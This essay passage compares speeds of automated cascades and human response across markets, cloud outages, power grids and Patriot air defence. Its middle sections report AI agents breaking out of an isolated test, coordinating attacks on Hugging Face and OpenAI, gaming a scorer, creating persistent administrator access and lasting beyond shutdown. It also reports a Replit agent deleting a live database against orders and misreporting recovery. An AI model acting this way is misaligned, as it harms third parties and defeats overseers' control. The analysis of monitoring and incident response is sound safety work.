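The American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Other firms' programs did not drive the failure. According to an SEC order of October 2013, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new type of order activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. The function was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that tracked how much had been filled.

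Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Before the market opened, it had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff tried to stop the faulty trading before they understood its cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

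The Knight case is a fast failure with a temporary loss of control. Other firms' programs traded with Knight, but their reactions did not cause its software to send more orders, so the case provides evidence about intervention time but almost none about mutual escalation.

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in individual US share prices between 2006 and 2011, all far too short for any intervention. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in check. They suggested that the events occurred when many trading programs crowded into the same few strategies.

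The speed of these events is well established, but their cause is less certain. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012) attributed most such mini-crashes to a type of large order that trades through all the available offers on one exchange without checking for better prices elsewhere. One such order could move a price ten times in a row without any other program reacting. Most of these price jumps also ended without human help, as an exchange between agents does in the growth model when g is below 1.

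No investigation appears to have traced a comparable crash to AI agents trading with one another. The closest well-known case involves simpler programs that trade on the news. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large US companies, fell about 1% and recovered within minutes. Many traders blamed programs that scanned headlines, but people had also read the message, and it is unclear how much each contributed. The lack of later cases is only mildly reassuring, because trading records show who placed an order but not necessarily what kind of software chose it.

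### Two cloud outages

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had a major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began when two copies of the same program interfered with each other, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on, and computers find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly creates new lists of addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

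One Enactor was working unusually slowly through a list. It had checked at the start that this list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address for the Northern Virginia region, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list and begun deleting outdated ones. The slow Enactor replaced the new list with its older one, which the second Enactor then deleted as outdated. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the main address no longer pointed to any server. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

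Engineers started investigating immediately and identified the address records as the source by 12:38 a.m., after 50 minutes. By 1:15 they had repaired some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery. The address records were complete again by 2:25, which removed the original fault, but the outage continued for nearly 12 more hours.

EC2, the AWS service that provides virtual servers, depends on a program that must keep renewing its claim on each physical machine. During the database outage these claims gradually expired, and at 2:25 the program began trying to renew them. There were so many that the renewals timed out before finishing, and each failure added work to the queue, a condition AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting new work and restarting selected machines at 4:14. By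 5:28 the program had renewed every claim.

The recovery then caused another problem. The system that sends network settings to new servers had its own backlog, so some servers went into service before their settings arrived. Automatic health checks classified working equipment as faulty and removed it, then restored it when a later check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the delays caused it to remove more capacity. Monitoring software detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers stopped it at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removals. The outage as a whole ended at 2:20 p.m., though AWS did not finish restoring some customers' databases until the next morning.

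The first conflict between the Enactors ended almost instantly and did not grow. The queue and the health checks caused the escalation later, over hours in which skilled engineers were already at work. Although the engineers owned every machine involved and could read all the logs, they needed nearly two hours to find an effective way to clear the first queue.

On 12 June 2025, the program that checks incoming requests to Google Cloud failed in every region at about the same time, causing an outage. According to Google's incident report, a change to the settings that control customers' usage limits contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The blank fields crashed the program because of a flaw in code that Google had added two weeks earlier.

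Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10, but the command that disabled the faulty code did not take effect everywhere until about 40 minutes after the outage began. Most of the intervention time therefore came after they had found the cause. The problem spread worldwide through copying from a single source, without feedback. Feedback appeared during the recovery, when programs restarting together in one of the largest regions overloaded their shared database. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

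### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a clearer example of feedback that moved faster than people could act. The feedback depended on reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in a grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power keeps the voltage down, so the voltage rises if that equipment disconnects. Excessive voltage can damage machinery, so automatic protection disconnects power plants when the voltage crosses a limit.

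POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final report by a panel of 49 experts. Between 12:03 and 12:22 p.m. the grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth between regions. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations.

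From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Their settings kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to output, so they absorbed less reactive power when the grid needed them to absorb more. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW, for reasons that Enlit, an energy-industry publisher, describes as unknown.

At 12:32:57 high voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz dropped another 727 MW at 12:33:16, and plants in several regions dropped 928 MW over the next two seconds. Each loss removed more of the equipment that was holding the voltage down, and the higher voltage disconnected more plants. By 12:33:19 the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Its last link to France failed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

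Spain had unused shunt reactors that could have helped. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, estimates that about 58% of shunt-reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest manually and did not have time. The automatic defences worked as designed, but they protected mainly against a shortage of power. They disconnected customers to balance supply and demand, which could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

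The cascade took less than half a minute and left more than 50 million people without electricity. Restoring power took most of a day. Engineers had to rebuild the system in separate areas, and several attempts failed. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission network at about 4:00 a.m.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors and calls it the first of its kind. Some plants had protection set to disconnect them at a lower voltage than the rules required. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain at times allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, the level above which some generators were allowed to disconnect. In the cascade model, p, the chance that one disconnection leads to another, had become dangerously high across many plants at once.

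The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends controlling shunt reactors automatically, so that they respond as fast as the plants' protection. More automation would have made this system safer, provided that it pushed the voltage back towards normal. The blackout is a poor argument for keeping a person in every loop, since part of the problem was that people had to carry out the remedy while the plants disconnected automatically.

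### Data centres that disconnect together

A smaller event in Virginia on 10 July 2024 shows how two automatic protection systems can interact badly even when both work correctly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reconstructs it to the millisecond in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m. a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Grid equipment cut the power to the line and then tried several times to restore it, as designed, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and briefly lowered the voltage nearby.

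Data centres in the area had backup power for such dips. In many of them, a control system also counted the dips and switched the whole site to backup power, typically after three within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until someone reconnected it manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand in total, of which around 1,260 MW disappeared at the third dip and did not return for hours.

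When many customers disconnect from a grid at once, power stations suddenly produce too much electricity, which raises both frequency and voltage. In this case neither reached a dangerous level. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that supports it, and the frequency settled in about four minutes. NERC concluded that most of the loss came from the interaction between the repeated attempts to restore the line and the data centres' counting rule. The data centres' disconnection did not trigger further attempts to restore the line.

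Feedback did appear in a larger event on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and many other eastern states, reported preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. A 230-kilovolt line failed at 7:56 a.m., and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect as well. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind in PJM's history. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

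The second wave was about 37% as large as the first (g of about 0.37), and PJM does not mention a third. The cascade died out, which helps to explain why nine minutes was quick enough. But g would probably rise if more data centres were close enough to react when others dropped off the grid. As a crude estimate, if g is proportional to the amount of sensitive demand nearby, it would reach 1 with about 2.7 times as much demand. PJM's long-term forecast has data centres adding 30,000 MW of peak demand between 2024 and 2030, though this growth will not all be in one area.

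In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in a personal capacity, blames designs that companies copied from site to site. Each data centre's protection does its job by switching to backup power, which keeps the computers running. But when thousands of similar devices respond to the same voltage dip, the grid loses all of that demand at once. These devices are much simpler than AI agents, but agents that share a model can make correlated errors in the same way.

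Grid operators also struggle to predict how data centres will respond to a disturbance. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that planners' models could not predict this for 77% of the about 33,000 MW of data-centre demand that NERC evaluated. Charles Perrow warned about hidden interactions like these. NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that sudden losses of demand happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

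Mandatory rules have followed slowly. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to propose binding standards by the end of the year. Until then, grid regulation had treated data centres mainly as ordinary customers, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center*. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW with high-voltage connections (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM then submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

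NERC's first set of standards will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. PJM's November filing includes such rules for its own region, and The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* quotes PJM as wanting to prevent a repeat of the July event. Until either set of rules takes effect, data centres remain largely free to choose the settings that caused the disconnections.

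### How the speeds compare

The cases differ in how quickly one automated action led to the next and in how long an effective response took. Where no system reacted to another, the table gives the speed of the failure instead of an exchange period.

| Case | Exchange period or speed of failure | Time until an effective response |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Fractions of a second between trading programs; one minute for the fund's program | Automatic pause 13 minutes after the sale began; most share prices normal after 28 minutes |
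| Knight Capital, 2012 | No mutual exchange; almost 1,500 trades a second | About 45 minutes |
| Brief price jumps, 2006–2011 | Whole event within 1.5 seconds | Usually over before anyone could respond |
| AWS, 2025: address records | No repeated exchange; address lost immediately | 50 minutes to find the source; 2 hours 37 minutes to restore the records |
| AWS, 2025: server queue | Not reported | 1 hour 49 minutes to start an effective remedy; 3 hours 3 minutes to finish |
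| Google Cloud, 2025 | No mutual exchange at first; worldwide copying within seconds | 10 minutes to find the cause; about 40 minutes to disable the faulty code |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 19 seconds between the first two major losses, then about one second | No effective response before the collapse; up to about 16 hours to restore power |
| Virginia, 2024 | No mutual exchange; most demand lost on the third dip, after 16 seconds | About four minutes for frequency to settle; hours for demand to return |
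| Virginia, 2026 | Not reported | Nine minutes to bring the imbalance within limits |

The speed of a failure alone is a poor guide to the damage it does. Virginia's data centres disconnected within seconds, but the grid had enough spare capacity to absorb the loss, and people could correct the imbalance afterwards. The queue at AWS grew slowly enough for engineers to watch it, but servers stayed unavailable for hours because the engineers didn't know what to do. In Iberia, the interval between major losses shrank from 19 seconds to about one. An operator who judged the available time from the first interval would have greatly overestimated it, and a model with a fixed exchange period would have given the same overestimate.

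### Cascades without enemies

None of these cascades needed AI, and most involved nobody who wanted to do harm. Sarao's false orders are the partial exception, but the trading programs that passed contracts back and forth were only meant to make money. The programs and protection devices mostly followed short, fixed rules, and many worked as their designers intended.

The cases provide much less evidence about how adversaries would respond to each other. A power plant's protection system disconnects it at a set voltage, which engineers can look up or test, but a government may conceal its thresholds, change them during a crisis or mislead its rival about them. Markets also contain people who profit by buying at very low prices, which helps end a crash. The five-second pause depended on an exchange with authority over every trader, but rival states have no such authority above them.

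The sample is also biased towards failures. Investigators write long reports about large cascades, but nobody counts the small disturbances that grids and markets absorb every day. This evidence can show that people sometimes intervene too late, but not how often they will.

Even in these civilian cases, people took months to agree on what had happened. US regulators published their final report on the flash crash after almost five months. The Iberian panel, which included grid operators from both affected countries, took nearly eleven. Two hostile governments would have far less time and could not count on seeing each other's logs.

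## AI agents in commercial infrastructure

Unlike the programs in those cascades, AI agents choose their own next step. In July 2026 hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without their developer OpenAI noticing. OpenAI published its account in a technical report in August, and Hugging Face published a timeline based on its own logs and the agents'. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period it examined and could remove confidential details.

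### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must turn a known software weakness into a working attack and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Two of the models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and, more prominently, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

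The agents downloaded software from a single shared store, where one agent could leave text for others to find. The store connected all the agents, even though the setup was supposed to keep them isolated, with c in the cascade model equal to zero. Of the tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. According to OpenAI's report, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among these 198.

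Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up their main message board. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they believed would also check how they had obtained a flag. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. METR's explanation seems better supported because it draws on what the agents wrote at the time, but there was so much text that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

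### The two timelines

In the table, a worker is a program on Hugging Face's servers that processes datasets, and a cluster is a group of servers managed together. Times are in UTC.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the software store, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May |
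| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, took the store offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Regained internet access, started new message boards, took over an outside server and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not recognise what was happening |
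| 11–13 July | Extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, ran their first command there at 16:07 and spread to several clusters overnight | Hugging Face's tools detected an attack, but the alert did not page the on-call team at once. Staff cut off the agents on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
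| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 workers in total and downloaded four private code repositories.

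Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken by the agents between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions (320 an hour, or one every 11 seconds), according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by a small IT company. The real rates were probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

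A person can type a command every 22 seconds, so this pace was far slower than that of the trading programs in the flash crash. But to match it, a human team would have had to work in shifts for four and a half days and keep going even though most attempts failed. The pace on 11 July would also have been too much for the ten reviewers in the earlier queue example. "Volume is what changes the defensive problem," Hugging Face wrote, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

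The damage was small compared with the access the agents had gained. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared connected to the test. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's investigation told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*) that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

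### How the agents drew one another in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of its first message, on the evening of 8 July, the board had more than 50 participants and over a thousand messages.

Some agents began to manage others. METR estimates that one manager, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, though these did not always prevent conflicts. Some agents ran experiments to help the group even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks.

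Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return confidential data. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the agents' shared board, hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

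In the cascade model's terms, a single post could reach hundreds of agents (c), and each was very likely to react (p). The 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, so they were already inclined to cooperate, and p would have been lower for agents chosen at random. Growth slowed partly because few agents remained to recruit. The agents showed little self-correction (δ). METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help their peers.

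The attack slowed before Hugging Face cut the agents off. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and the number of recorded actions fell by about half that day. METR does not know why the runs ended. If they had continued, the attack might have been considerably worse.

### Where minutes and hours mattered

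Speed mattered most at Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. The agents posted the first stolen production credentials on their board 26 minutes after extracting confidential data. They first ran a command on a worker 11 hours later, and within another two hours they were running commands on several. If someone had shut down the dataset service within an hour of the first command, the agents would probably have controlled far fewer than 41 workers.

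Hugging Face's AI-based tools connected several weak signals and identified an attack, but the alert was not marked critical, and the company admitted that it lost valuable time as a result. The delay came in getting the warning to someone who could act on it. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had changed its alerts so that a serious one would page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

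At OpenAI on 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after an alert at 12:03. In between, agents began using stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They gained full control of a server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48.

Containing the agents took more than stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI reported that the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but it found another copy running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Meanwhile, agents based on a different model had regained administrator access using keys that earlier agents had left behind. Halting every agent in the original attack would not have prevented this,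 because the keys would still have worked.

### Failures of recognition, authority and communication

OpenAI's earlier mistakes had little to do with speed. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so handling it an hour faster would have made no difference. Responders already understood that agents were using the store as a message board and a way to move through the network, yet the on-call staff did not think the test had to stop. The activity may not have alarmed them because it resembled the hacking the agents had been assigned to do.

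OpenAI's response on 5 July was more forceful, but it treated the incident mainly as a software flaw. The company removed the agents' shared password, blocked the routes they had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders responsible for incident response, who could have delayed the restart, still did not know about the message board or did not see its significance, although one OpenAI team had noticed it in May and responders had found it in June. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

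OpenAI concedes in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Part of the problem had been growing for longer. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board was in use, and some training tasks had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. OpenAI later found that during one training run, agents had become much more likely to share information they should not have shared. People missed this feedback even though it took weeks.

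The next failure was between the companies, which did not connect the attack to OpenAI until 20 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer, on 17 July according to its own report, or on 16 July according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk the company gave. The link emerged after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its own evidence included the address of OpenAI's software store.

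By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, so quicker communication would not have protected that company, but it might have protected OpenAI. If the companies had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before agents took over part of its infrastructure.

### Whether production safeguards would have helped

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity, and found that its filters for dangerous requests would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. In a new experiment, running agents with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they run, and reports that this model would have flagged most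 of the dangerous actions in each record it was given.

These are predictions about what would have happened under different conditions. OpenAI calls the experiments with Codex and the reviewing model preliminary, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards or the claims in OpenAI's report. Detection alone might not have been enough, since a tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June and people let the test continue. The filters would have defeated the purpose of the test, because OpenAI cannot measure a model's hacking ability while blocking it from hacking.

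A low rate of misbehaviour can still matter when there are many agents. Cutting the rate a hundredfold would have left about seven attackers instead of 700, and on 11 July discoveries by one or two agents were enough to draw in hundreds. But those seven would have had far fewer willing partners, so the risk of a joint attack might have fallen much more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning, saying it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but an incident that has already been studied is easier to recognise than a new one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents,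 which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much a different prompt would have helped.

### Agents that damage their own company's systems

OpenAI's agents also harmed OpenAI itself. They used the software store so heavily that it became unavailable on 4 July, even though many of them needed it for their work. After the takeover of 19 July, the company had to rebuild a cluster, a database and storage systems. It reports no effect on customer data or its products.

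A single agent can do harm without any of this coordination. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

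In the Replit case, the deletion took effect too quickly for a supervisor to intervene, and no other system reacted to it. Requiring approval in advance, or denying the agent access to live data, would have prevented this. The deletion could be reversed because there was a backup.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The 44 cases show that such behavior is not isolated, but calculating its rate would also require knowing how many times agents behaved as intended.

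### An espionage campaign with people at a few decision points

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it.

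At its peak the software made thousands of requests, often several per second. This rate can't be compared directly with the one action every 22 seconds at Hugging Face, because one recorded action may involve many requests to a model. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which never had to wait for approval, the espionage campaign needed an operator to agree before it could start a new stage. Within each stage, it could run at the speed of the software.

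Human approval gave the operators of the espionage campaign a chance to catch errors, which they needed because Claude sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found. It also let them decide how far to go, so the result was deliberate. It did not protect the targets, because the operators wanted the attacks to succeed. A government that discovered such an attack could reasonably hold someone responsible for choosing to carry it out, but drawing the same conclusion about the Hugging Face attack would have been a serious mistake.

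Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating it, banning accounts and warning victims. It could cut off the attackers because they were using its service. A defender could not do this to a group running an open model on its own computers.

### Coordination and speed without mutual escalation

The Hugging Face case is the clearest evidence of coordination among AI agents. The agents started coordinating on their own, and this led to escalation in the infrastructure sense. Human operators coordinated the espionage campaign. That campaign and the Replit case are better evidence of speed, but in neither did agents draw one another into something nobody had planned.

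None of these cases involved two sides escalating against each other. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever Hugging Face closed a route, so they did react to its defences. But Hugging Face responded by repairing flaws, cancelling credentials and rebuilding servers. These measures obstructed the agents but did not attack them. In the two-sided growth model, b was close to zero. The attack grew because agents on the same side reacted to one another.

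Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself, mainly to detect the attack and analyse the logs. Safeguards in Anthropic's models blocked much of the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran itself. It reports that the work then took hours instead of days. Using AI for the analysis shortened the time people needed to understand the attack, without adding anything that the agents could react to.

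While stopping the attack, Hugging Face did reach outside its own network to retrieve some of the attacking agents' logs from a server they were using as a base. The server belonged to an unsuspecting customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. Retrieving the logs helped the investigation, and there is no sign that it made the attack worse. But a defensive agent with permission to disable such a server automatically could have harmed a bystander, much as the first agent did in the invented case of the two supply networks.

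Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The thought experiment is useful because Hugging Face spent a week after the attack not knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not know that it was. Between states, an attack like this would be accidental escalation. The victim would have no quick way to find out that it was accidental, and the attacker could not apologise for an attack it had not yet discovered. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and repaired its systems, but a state with its own offensive agents could also have used them to retaliate.

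## Accidents in air defence and missile warning

Air defence crews often have less than a minute to act, so they handed parts of the decision to fire to machines decades before AI agents existed.

Suppose an air-defence battery's radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, flying towards the battery at 1 kilometre a second. The crew wants to destroy the missile at least 20 kilometres from the battery, so the interceptor must reach it within 80 seconds of detection. An interceptor that also averages 1 kilometre a second needs 20 seconds to travel that distance, so it must launch within 60 seconds. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) on Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, allow 20 seconds for selecting a launcher and sending data to the interceptor, so the crew must decide to fire within 40 seconds of detection. The slides also allow 10 to 60 seconds for identifying the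 target. That leaves the crew at most 30 seconds to decide, and the slowest identification would finish 20 seconds after the deadline.

If the missile flew at 1.5 kilometres a second, the crew would have about 3 seconds left after the fastest identification. At 2 kilometres a second, they would have to start preparing the interceptor at the moment of detection, before identifying anything. Doubling the radar's range to 200 kilometres would help much more than quicker reactions. With the original missile, the crew would then have 80 seconds left even after the slowest identification.

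Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a person in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for over 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic.

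Failing to fire can also be deadly. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery did not fire at a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the failure to a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. Such losses give commanders good reason to train crews to shoot early.

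### Two allied aircraft in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men on the jet.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, lists several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a jet starting its descent could meet them. Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the error. A radar unit sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft automatically returns the right code.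 But the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no access to the wider picture of air traffic, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

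The inquiry also found that because the jet's flight path was changing, the computer would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which discouraged them from using the little time they had. It is less clear how much the system did by itself. Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using automatic mode at this stage of the war, but according to the ministry's summary, which does not mention a mode, the crew launched the missile.

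After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system fired. This precaution failed on 2 April when, according to Hawley, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile, found a nearby US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

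The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's official summary, which gives a different account. In it, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile. Each report made the operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree about whether anyone knowingly ordered the shot, and the public evidence does not settle it. In both versions, a human check existed and failed. The second battery's agreement added little evidence if the same kind of equipment was making the same kind of error.

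The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles in the war. It blamed the friendly-fire incidents on poor IFF, weak links between sensors and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. This war had only nine missile engagements but about 41,000 coalition flights. An automatic system can be right about almost every aircraft it sees and still be wrong in many of the cases where it fires. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights, but those two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired at.

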